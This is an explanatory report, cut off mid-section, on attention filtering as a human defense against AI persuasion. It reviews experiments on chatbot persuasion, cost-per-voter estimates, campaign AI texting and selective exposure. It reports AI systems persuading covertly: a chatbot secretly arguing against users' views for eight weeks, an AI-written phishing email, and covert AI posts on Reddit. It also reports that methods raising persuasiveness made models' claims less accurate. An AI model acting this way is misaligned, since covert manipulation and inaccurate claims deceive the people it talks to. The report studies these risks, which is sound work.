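# Attention Filtering as a Human Defense Against Machine Persuasion at Scale

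## Why persuasion needs attention first

Attention filtering is the sorting of messages into those a person notices and spends time on and those the person ignores or never notices. People do it by habit, as when they skip a banner advertisement, and by choice, as when they cancel a subscription or block a caller. Any habit, tool or institution that sorts messages this way is an attention filter. This report calls a filter personal if people apply it for themselves and shared if an institution runs it for many people, as with a spam filter, a social media platform's ranking or a law.

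Filtering has become a question for AI safety because of AI persuaders, which are systems that someone has instructed or trained to move people toward a chosen belief or action. Such a system can write to millions of people and answer each of them individually, but it cannot persuade anyone who never reads what it writes. People who filter well can therefore protect themselves even from arguments they could not rebut.

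### Scarce attention

The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention*, 2015). People then need a way to divide their attention among more sources than they can follow. Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018) credits Simon with moving the conversation from the supply of information to the attention it takes up.

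Generative AI makes messages much cheaper to produce, but it does not give people more time to read them. Getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) goes further and predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of exposure, with most people still consuming little political news. Much of the material in later sections bears on whether this forecast will hold.

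### Receiving and accepting

The standard account in political science of how attention comes before persuasion is the Receive-Accept-Sample model, from John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In this model, people receive some of the messages in circulation, accept some of those, and answer pollsters from whichever accepted ideas come to mind at that moment.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare reproduce an axiom for each of the first two steps. The reception axiom is that the more a person engages mentally with an issue, the more likely they are to come across and understand messages about it. Under the resistance axiom, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only so far as they know enough to notice the conflict.

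Engagement therefore exposes people to more messages but also makes them more likely to reject the ones they receive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a political enthusiast receives 90% of a campaign's messages and accepts 10% of those, while someone who ignores politics receives 10% and accepts 70%. The enthusiast accepts 9% of all the messages and the other person accepts 7%. Someone in between, who receives half and accepts 40% of those, accepts 20%. In this example, inattention protects the second person about as well as knowledge protects the first, and the moderately engaged person is the easiest to persuade.

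Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) judged that the core of the model "remains sound" and traced its two-step idea to older research on attitude change. He was more critical of the book's scope, because the model explains opinions that political leaders induce and people then state in surveys, but misses opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. He also cites work by Gabriel Lenz showing that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote. Changes in survey answers can therefore somewhat overstate acceptance, which here means any change in belief, attitude or action after exposure.

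Exposure means that a message reaches someone's attention. An email that is delivered but never opened exposes no one to its message, and neither does a video playing in a browser tab nobody is watching.

Laboratory studies of persuasion tend to skip the attention step, because participants have agreed to read or watch the material. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, included it by applying Zaller's two steps to political chatbots. They also asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect measured in a survey experiment would carry over to YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was about 14%, even though the advertisements were certain to play, and individual answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

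### Reach multiplied by effect

The two steps give a simple formula for what a message does to a whole population:

mass effect = people targeted × share exposed × average change per exposed person

In a hypothetical campaign in a city of a million adults, a ten-second clip gets the attention of 40% of them and changes the minds of 0.5% of those who watch. A long conversation with a skilled persuader changes the minds of 10% of those who have it, but only 0.5% of the adults agree to one.

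- Clip: 1,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.005 = 2,000 people persuaded
- Conversation: 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 500 people persuaded

The conversation is twenty times as persuasive per person, and the clip still has four times the effect.

Because the terms multiply, halving exposure reduces persuasion as much as halving acceptance, provided the other terms stay the same. They often won't, because the last term is an average over the people who pay attention, and a filter changes who those people are. Suppose 100,000 easily swayed viewers account for 1,500 of the clip's 2,000 converts, and the other 300,000 viewers learn to skip it. Exposure falls by three quarters, but the number of people persuaded falls by only one quarter. A filter used mostly by wary people can therefore look very effective in audience figures while protecting few of the people who need it.

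The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that both terms matter in principle, but exposure matters more in practice because it varies more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore generally have a larger total effect than a highly persuasive one with an ordinary audience.

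Data from video platforms support the claim about reach. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) found that on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, the most popular 0.1% of videos received 58.8% of all views, while the bottom 80% received 1.6%. The average video in that top group therefore had 588 times the views of the average video on the platform. Views on TikTok seem similarly concentrated, though less extremely. *SILC* (2026) found that a fifth of 2.65 million TikTok videos drew four fifths of the views. View counts measure attention only roughly, since a view that ends in an instant swipe is hardly exposure.

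Persuasiveness varies far less than reach. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 survey respondents. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018 races below the presidential level, 1.2 points in such races in 2020 and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives the standard deviations of the true effects as 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points. An advertisement two standard deviations above the 2018 average would move vote choice by about 5 points, a little over twice the average, compared with the factor of several hundred for reach on Kuaishou.

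Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated both the persuasive force and the reach of vaccine-related links on Facebook during the first three months of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. They tested 130 headlines on thousands of survey participants, used the results to predict the persuasive force of 13,206 widely circulated links, and multiplied each prediction by the number of people who had viewed the link. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that stories flagged as misinformation by fact-checkers did the most damage per view but drew only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged vaccine-skeptical stories lowered people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much in total. One headline from a respected news outlet had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together. The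 factor of 46 is rough because it is extrapolated from what people said they intended to do, but it would have to be wrong by a very wide margin to reverse the ranking. Facebook's fact-checking was a shared filter aimed at the most false content, and most of the harm came from content it was not built to catch.

The case for exposure is weaker in some settings. Once a campaign has bought its airtime, its exposure is fixed, and it can improve only by running a better advertisement. Hewitt and colleagues found in simulations that choosing an above-average advertisement over a below-average one could decide a close election, and that a campaign might do best to spend over 10% of its media budget on testing. The formula also does not fit fraud very well, because a swindler who needs only one wealthy victim does not need to persuade many people.

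### Persuasion and manipulation

People need to defend themselves against only some kinds of persuasion. Bengio and colleagues report that experts often distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion influences people through honest and rational arguments, so that they authentically endorse what they come to believe. Manipulation influences people toward some goal without their full awareness or understanding. Many ethicists consider manipulation harmful in itself because manipulated people are not in control of their own behavior.

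Persuasion by AI ranges from arguments people can check to outright deception. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, someone doubted that burning jet fuel could have brought down the World Trade Center, because it does not burn hot enough to melt steel. A chatbot replied that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius, well below its melting point, a claim the doubter can check. In another example, an AI model used a profile of its target to write a phishing email that poses as an invitation to collaborate on research. The email works only as long as the target misunderstands what it is.

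Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation, and much of what people see is hard to classify. The most-viewed vaccine headline on Facebook was about a doctor who had died two weeks after vaccination. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline left readers to conclude that the vaccine was to blame. Whether the headline was manipulative depends on how much weight one gives to intent, literal truth and the impression readers take away.

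The difficulty is worse for attention filters than for most other defenses, because a filter has to act before the person has heard the argument. Someone who blocks everything persuasive is safe from manipulation but also cut off from every good reason to change their mind. A useful filter blocks the messages its user would, on reflection, prefer to have missed, called "unwanted" messages below.

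### How to score a filter

Every filter lets some unwanted messages through and stops some wanted ones. Signal detection theory measures both kinds of mistake. The hit rate is the share of unwanted messages that the filter stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wanted messages that it stops. The theory applies to people as readily as to software, and *Quantifying Susceptibility to Spear Phishing in a High School Environment* (2020) uses it to study how email users decide whether to click a link.

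The two rates together reflect two separate properties of the filter. Imagine that it gives each message a score for how suspicious it looks and stops everything above some threshold. Unwanted messages score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination is how far apart the groups lie, and strictness is how low the filter sets its threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, gives the usual formulas, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

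d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 15.9% becomes −1. Discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the groups. It is positive for a lenient filter, which stops little, and negative for a strict one. Both formulas assume that the two groups have bell-shaped scores with equal spread, which will be only approximately true of real messages.

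The table applies five invented filters to an inbox with 100 unwanted and 1,000 wanted messages.

| Filter | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Unwanted messages stopped | Wanted messages stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2 | +1 | 50 | 23 |
| Moderate | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2 | 0 | 84 | 159 |
| Strict | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2 | −1 | 98 | 500 |
| Sharper | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3 | 0 | 93 | 67 |
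| Indiscriminate | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 | −1 | 84 | 841 |

The lenient, moderate and strict filters are equally good at telling messages apart. They differ only in their thresholds, so more hits come with more false alarms. Only the sharper filter has both more hits and fewer false alarms than the moderate one. The indiscriminate filter has the same hit rate as the moderate one but cannot tell messages apart at all, so a hit rate alone is nearly worthless as evidence that a defense works. For instance, an experiment meant to teach people to reject false headlines may only have taught them to reject headlines in general. People can quickly become stricter by trusting less, but they need knowledge, or better information about where a message comes from, to discriminate better.

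A filter's errors also depend on the mix of messages. In this inbox, the moderate filter stops nearly two wanted messages for every unwanted one because wanted messages are much more common. If the proportions were reversed, with 1,000 unwanted messages and 100 wanted, the same filter would stop only 16 wanted messages but let 159 unwanted ones through.

### Where each filter acts

Most attention filters lower the share of people exposed. People do this for themselves when they choose a newspaper, scroll past an advertisement, leave their phone in another room or decline to hear out a known liar. Spam filters and platform rankings do it for millions of people at once, usually without anyone noticing what is missing. A law can act earlier by reducing the number of people targeted, for instance by forbidding advertisers to single out children.

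Inoculation prepares people to resist persuasion by warning them about it and showing them a weakened or explained example. It works mainly by reducing acceptance: people still receive the message, but it is meant to change fewer minds. The warning can also reduce exposure if it leads people to stop reading.

AI assistants that screen messages for a user are harder to classify. An assistant that deletes a sales pitch prevents exposure. If it passes on a two-line summary instead, the user still sees the pitch, but in the assistant's wording, which affects whether the user accepts it.

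## What AI persuaders achieve, and how few people they reach

On average, people who argue about politics with an AI persuader move toward its position, and further than they would with a skilled human. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from paid study participants. When campaigns and researchers have tried to start such conversations with the general public, only 1–2% of people have answered.

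### Effects on people who are listening

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model was instructed to argue for one side of an issue from a list of 707. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

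Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message, and with GPT-4.5 it was 52% more persuasive. The message moved readers by about 7 points, and conversation moved participants by about 10. By these figures, someone who reads a persuader's message but never replies avoids only about a third of the effect a conversation would have.

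A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Chen and colleagues found similar fading in an experiment where a chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points right after the chat, and about 5 points of that gain remained a month later. If repetition is what keeps people from drifting back to their old opinions, a filter that lets the first message through but blocks the follow-ups would still help.

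Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also made models more persuasive by letting a second model pick their replies. They trained this second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The method added 2.3 points on average to open models, which anyone can download. A model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts differed less from one another. Strong persuasion is therefore available to groups with little money, and AI companies cannot prevent it just by keeping their own models from persuading people.

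The researchers tried eight rhetorical strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. Strategies that produced more factual claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background, which people have often feared most, added less than half a point.

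Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. Many people treat specific facts and figures as a sign that a source knows its subject, and AI persuaders can produce them very easily.

### AI against skilled humans

A skilled human can also change someone's mind in conversation, so the effects above do not show that AI adds much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people who had good reason to do well. One group came from the top tenth of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers. Another was made up of 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had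 three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research, and the best could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only about a point, which could be due to chance.

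The AI's lead came from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers tested a restricted AI that wrote about 51 words per reply and waited as long as a human would. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

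Reading less gives only partial protection against AI persuasion. The restricted AI wrote about 330 words over a typical conversation, compared with about 1,900 for the unrestricted one, but it still moved people by almost 10 points, compared with about 14. Cutting the length of each reply by five sixths thus removed only about 30% of the persuasion, so most of the effect came with the first few hundred words. A strict reading limit reduces the AI's persuasiveness to about that of a human debater, while declining the conversation would have prevented the whole effect.

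The comparison is inexact because an AI told to write 50 words will choose its best points, while someone who stops 50 words into a long reply sees only its opening and might be persuaded less. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

### From opinions to votes and donations

Most of these experiments measured stated opinions on policies, about which many people have no firm view. In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case, the 2024 American presidential election, with more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point preference scale. AEI, an American think tank, puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. A pro-Trump chatbot moved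 Harris supporters by a little over two points, according to Smithsonian magazine, and effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

AI persuaders can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior, such as signing petitions and donating money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had an AI compete with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm for donations to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective. Canvassers usually work on doorsteps or by phone, but the experiment limited them to text, where the AI can write far more than they can.

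### What it costs to start a conversation

All these participants had already agreed to listen. Chen and colleagues measured how hard it is to get people to agree. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with an AI. One version, which offered a dollar for chatting, reached 8,253 users. Of these, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73, or 0.9%, wrote two or more.

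Most of the other 99% were presumably just scrolling past an advertisement. They had not weighed the chatbot's arguments or recognized it as a persuader. Their inattention protected them, but it depended on the chatbot appearing in a form that people already ignore.

The researchers went on to compare chatbots with campaign videos by estimating what each would cost per persuaded voter, meaning one additional supporter of the policy in question:

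cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ share of those people persuaded

For the chatbot, they set the share of people persuaded at 5%, the effect left after a month in their survey experiment. With the one-dollar offer, the advertisements cost $96.35 and the gift cards $168, or $2.59 for each of the 102 people who wrote something. Computing added about 5 cents per person, and dividing the total of $2.64 by 0.05 gives $53 per persuaded voter. The figure was $74 without the payment and $48 on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least twice raises the $53 to $73.

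Chen and colleagues compared the chatbot with unskippable YouTube video ads, which campaign practitioners say cost $50 per thousand views. The videos had also produced a 5-point effect after a month, but among survey participants who were told to watch carefully. The researchers assumed that only 1% of this effect would remain in the field, which is 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views. At that rate, the ads cost $100 per persuaded voter, which makes the chatbot look cheaper.

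This comparison depends almost entirely on the 1%, which was the lowest answer in the researchers' survey of experts. The median answer was 14%. The researchers also applied no discount to the chatbot. Both choices favor it, as the table shows.

| Method | Share of survey effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube video | 1% | $100 |
| YouTube video | 14% | $7 |
| Chatbot | 100% | $48 to $74 |
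| Chatbot | 14% | $343 to $529 |

At the experts' median, the video costs about $7 per voter. It becomes cheaper than even the cheapest chatbot once slightly over 2% of its survey effect survives. The last row of the table probably discounts the chatbot too much, because part of the discount for videos reflects viewers who look away, and someone who types replies is paying attention. The chatbot's effect should still be discounted somewhat, because when Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, people from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those from Meta.

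The chatbot is also hard to scale. The researchers estimate that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages and persuade 57,000 voters. They suspect even this estimate is too high, since people respond more readily to a university than to a campaign. Among Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users, the chatbot would persuade 5,500. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people, and would persuade 21,000 voters if 1% of the effect survives or about 290,000 if 14% does.

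In the 2025 experiments, the chatbots were no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements among people who saw them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they now outperform advertisements. But the gap in cost remains. At $2.39 per conversation, a chatbot would have to persuade about a third of the people it talks to, and keep them persuaded for a month, to match a video that wins voters at $7 each.

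Computing is a small part of the cost, so finding cheaper ways to reach people would help a persuader much more than cheaper computing would. If people were already talking to the chatbot for another reason, 5-cent conversations that persuaded 5% of them would cost $1 per voter persuaded.

### Persuasion inside a chatbot people already use

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Whoever controls such a chatbot could slip political arguments into conversations about other things, and users would have no advertisement to scroll past. Sellers have the same opportunity. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studies chatbots that promote sponsored products to shoppers.

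In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested covert political persuasion in a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

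Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Several things could explain the difference. People may rarely bring up economic policy while using a chatbot, so the stealth group may have seen few arguments about it. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose also cannot present large numbers of facts, the method that works best in open argument. Because the open conversation came at the end, its effect may have had little time to fade. The stealth estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. The true effect of stealth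 could be zero or perhaps three times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to that of the open conversation.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is strong for campaigns and foreign governments, which have to find an audience first, but weaker for a company that already has one. A lasting shift of 1 percentage point would be slightly larger than the effect the average 2020 presidential advertisement had in surveys. Among 100 million users, it would amount to a million people, at almost no additional cost to the company. It is unknown whether the shift would last or carry over to issues on which people hold firmer views.

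### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns tried out conversational AI on voters during 2026, mostly by text message. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI", told CBS News that choosing to use it was probably the campaign's most complicated decision.

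Two organizations set up a virtual assistant that texted undecided voters before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, it offered to answer questions about the record of the eventual winner, liberal candidate Chris Taylor, and "why it matters".

People in the trade disagree about how much AI adds to campaign texting. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some expect it to transform campaigning because it can answer voters' questions and gather data on their concerns. Others think texting is a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that campaigns already send so many texts that many voters have begun to tune them out. The startup's founder said that some people reply more readily and at greater length when they know they are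 texting with an AI, but offered only anecdotes.

The only published reply rate is low. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign that told CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, of every 100,000 voters targeted, 1,700 replied and 170 to 340 stayed for at least an hour. The reply rate is close to what Chen and colleagues saw on Meta, even though a text arrives on the voter's own phone and is free to answer.

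Voice calls might reach people who ignore texts. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper's report on an American study, describes an AI that phoned about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Male and female voices worked about equally well, and the results varied with the topic and the person. People still have to answer the phone and stay on the line.

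### Does AI persuasion fail outside the laboratory?

Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and that they are not. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost badly. Polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, so AI messages don't seem to have produced a late swing toward the Republicans that the polls missed.

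The election results are weak evidence for this. Like any other advertisement, an AI-generated one cannot answer a viewer's objections, so we can learn little from its failure about chatbots that can. Parties also win and lose for many reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Judging by election results alone, one could also count Taylor's victory in Wisconsin as a success for AI texting.

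Polls could not have detected the effect of AI texting even if the chatbots had worked as well as they do in experiments. Suppose a campaign had texted every voter in a state, 1.7% had replied, and the chatbot had persuaded 10% of those people to support the candidate. Support would have risen by 0.17 percentage points, too little to notice in polls that were off by four points. The missing swing is therefore evidence against the idea that AI moved large numbers of voters late in the campaign, but it doesn't show how persuasive the chatbots were to the few who replied. Human campaigning also often has minimal effects in the field, as Chen and colleagues point out, so a weak result in an election would not set AI apart.

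Tadepalli's other main evidence comes from covert influence operations. OpenAI's first report on foreign groups that used its models covered five operations and rated them on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads among real audiences. None scored above 2. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Those operations had the usual trouble reaching people, but they are also the ones that OpenAI caught. Better ones may be harder to catch, and OpenAI's records would not include a group that runs an open model on its own computers. Readers may not notice AI posts, and so may not report them. AI has already taken part covertly in online debate, in the discontinued Reddit experiment that *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes. Still, an operation can hardly persuade millions of people unless millions see its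 posts, and researchers can often find and count such posts. Undetected success is therefore more plausible against small audiences, such as the members of one committee or the moderators of one forum, than against a whole electorate.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts the experimental results and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He considers it difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuaders for the foreseeable future, including useful ones such as a chatbot that helps people quit smoking. If the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* is right about audience sizes, AI could help a persuader more by winning a bigger audience than by arguing better.

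Tadepalli goes further than the essay in thinking that experiments exaggerate acceptance as well as exposure. People who volunteer for a study may not hold their opinions strongly, and they trust the AI by default. If exposure is the main obstacle, AI persuaders will become much more effective once they can enter conversations that people already want to have. But if people outside experiments also resist the arguments, the effects will stay modest even then.

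Kalla's experiment partly supports the first view, because a single open conversation had a large effect on people who had spent eight weeks using a chatbot for their own purposes. But these people too had signed up for a study. A voter who answers an unexpected text from a campaign may be more suspicious, or may have replied only to complain.

Campaigns could find out fairly cheaply by experimenting on the people who reply to their texts. The chatbot would try to persuade a random half of them and simply answer the others' questions. If support ended up 10 percentage points higher in the first group, about 400 survey answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. At a reply rate of 1.7%, a campaign would need to text roughly 50,000 voters, and more if some of those who replied skipped the survey. Texting a random half of a voter list and surveying both halves would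 not work, because the same effect would raise support by only 0.17 points across everyone texted, and detecting that would take more than a million survey answers from each half.

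## Choosing sources: selective exposure and news avoidance

By choosing a news channel, a person filters thousands of later messages without having to judge each one. This also blocks persuaders the person has never heard of, as long as they appear only on other channels. The weakness is that people tend to choose sources that agree with what they already believe, which psychologists call selective exposure.

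### Do people prefer agreement?

The modern theory of selective exposure comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger, who argued in 1957 that conflict among a person's beliefs, decisions and actions causes an unpleasant state called cognitive dissonance. People who have committed to a view therefore look for information that supports it and neglect information that does not.

Researchers usually test selective exposure by asking people for their opinion and then offering them a choice of articles or talks, half of which agree with it. In an early experiment from 1961, mothers said whether they thought heredity or environment mattered more in child development. They then overwhelmingly chose to hear a speech that supported their own view.

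Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed the research in 1965 and found that laboratory studies contradicted Festinger's prediction about as often as they confirmed it. They accepted that people mostly come across agreeable information in daily life, but doubted that people seek it out. According to *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation*, they argued that people's education, occupation and social ties determine much of what they hear, which happens to match their beliefs. A union member, for example, hears arguments for unions at work without seeking them out. *Attitudes in a Polarized World* (2023) traces the name for this, "de facto" selective exposure, to Sears and Freedman's 1967 review.

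People who avoid opposing arguments on purpose will probably keep doing so in a new job or on a new app, but people whose surroundings filtered those arguments out lose that defense when their surroundings change.

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, settled part of the dispute with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It covered 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred congenial information, meaning information that supported their existing attitudes, beliefs or behavior. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations (written d = 0.36), which the researchers describe as moderate. Their method also allows the effect to be restated as odds:

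odds of choosing congenial information = e^(1.81 × d)

For d = 0.36, the odds are 1.92 to 1, so someone choosing between one congenial and one opposing article would pick the congenial one about 66% of the time. The table applies the same conversion to some of the conditions that Hart and colleagues compared.

| Condition | Effect (d) | Congenial share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66% |
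| Issue tied to personal values | 0.51 | 72% |
| Issue not tied to personal values | 0.24 | 61% |
| Closed-minded people | 0.69 | 78% |
| Open-minded people | 0.11 | 55% |
| Low confidence in one's view | 0.45 | 69% |
| High confidence in one's view | 0.23 | 60% |
| Information from experts | 0.41 | 68% |
| Information from novices or peers | 0.00 | 50% |
| Opposing information more useful for a task | −0.39 | 33% |

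Hart and colleagues explain the pattern by two motives. People want to defend their views, so they prefer information that agrees with them, and they want to be accurate, so they prefer the information that is most useful. The second motive is sometimes stronger, as when people who expected to debate an issue preferred to read the other side's arguments so they could prepare a rebuttal. Only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis had a task of this kind, only six consisted of closed-minded people, and only six consisted of open-minded people, so the estimates for these groups are less certain than the overall average.

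People filter more when they are less confident in their views, which suggests that selective exposure serves as a defense. The results for expertise may mean that people avoid opponents who seem competent, or that they are drawn to experts on their own side. The studies can't separate these explanations because the sources people agreed with and the sources they opposed were nearly always equally expert.

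Dissonance may also be the wrong explanation for the preference. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, a study of the German debate over refugees, found no general tendency for people with stronger ideologies to be more selective. One would expect that tendency if they were avoiding discomfort. The study suggests that people may want to share a view of reality with others, and that this desire is stronger among conservatives.

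### What people watch and read

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, and more than four fifths of the groups consisted of university students. A typical participant chose from two articles on each side. Outside the laboratory, people have far more to choose from and can also skip the news entirely.

Records of what people do online show less sorting than the experiments might suggest. *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021) examined Americans' web browsing and found that most people, whatever their politics, had fairly moderate media diets. The distributions for Democrats and Republicans overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and by roughly 50% in 2016. A small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of visits to slanted websites.

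Television news audiences are more divided than web audiences. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) tracked tens of thousands of American adults each month from 2016 to 2019. It counted people as partisan-segregated if at least half of their news time in a month went to sources that leaned to one side. By this measure, about 17% of Americans were segregated through television, split almost evenly between left and right, and about 4% were segregated through the web.

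These figures depend on which channels count as partisan and on the threshold used. The 17% figure is based on classifying CNN as left-leaning. If only MSNBC counts as left-leaning and the threshold rises to three quarters of a person's news time, the television figure falls to 8.6%. The corresponding strict figure for the web is about 1%, still well below television. However, the web data cover only laptops and desktop computers, not phones.

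Television viewers were also several times more likely to keep a partisan news diet from one month to the next. Muise and colleagues attribute this partly to inertia, because someone who has picked a channel sees whatever it shows next. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue that people can form a habit of watching a partisan channel for reasons other than its politics, and so end up watching coverage whose slant they don't fully share. They found that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and that relatively few of the viewers who share a channel's politics also watch the other side.

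Most Americans do not choose their news sources in a way that shuts out their political opponents. Many see little political news of any kind, which protects them from persuasion by either side. Strict filtering by source is mostly limited to a minority who follow politics closely and would probably have rejected many opposing arguments anyway.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Learning what a source filter keeps out requires getting people to drop it. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla did this in 2020 with 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that these viewers watched an average of 14 hours of its prime-time programs a week and that most were strongly conservative.

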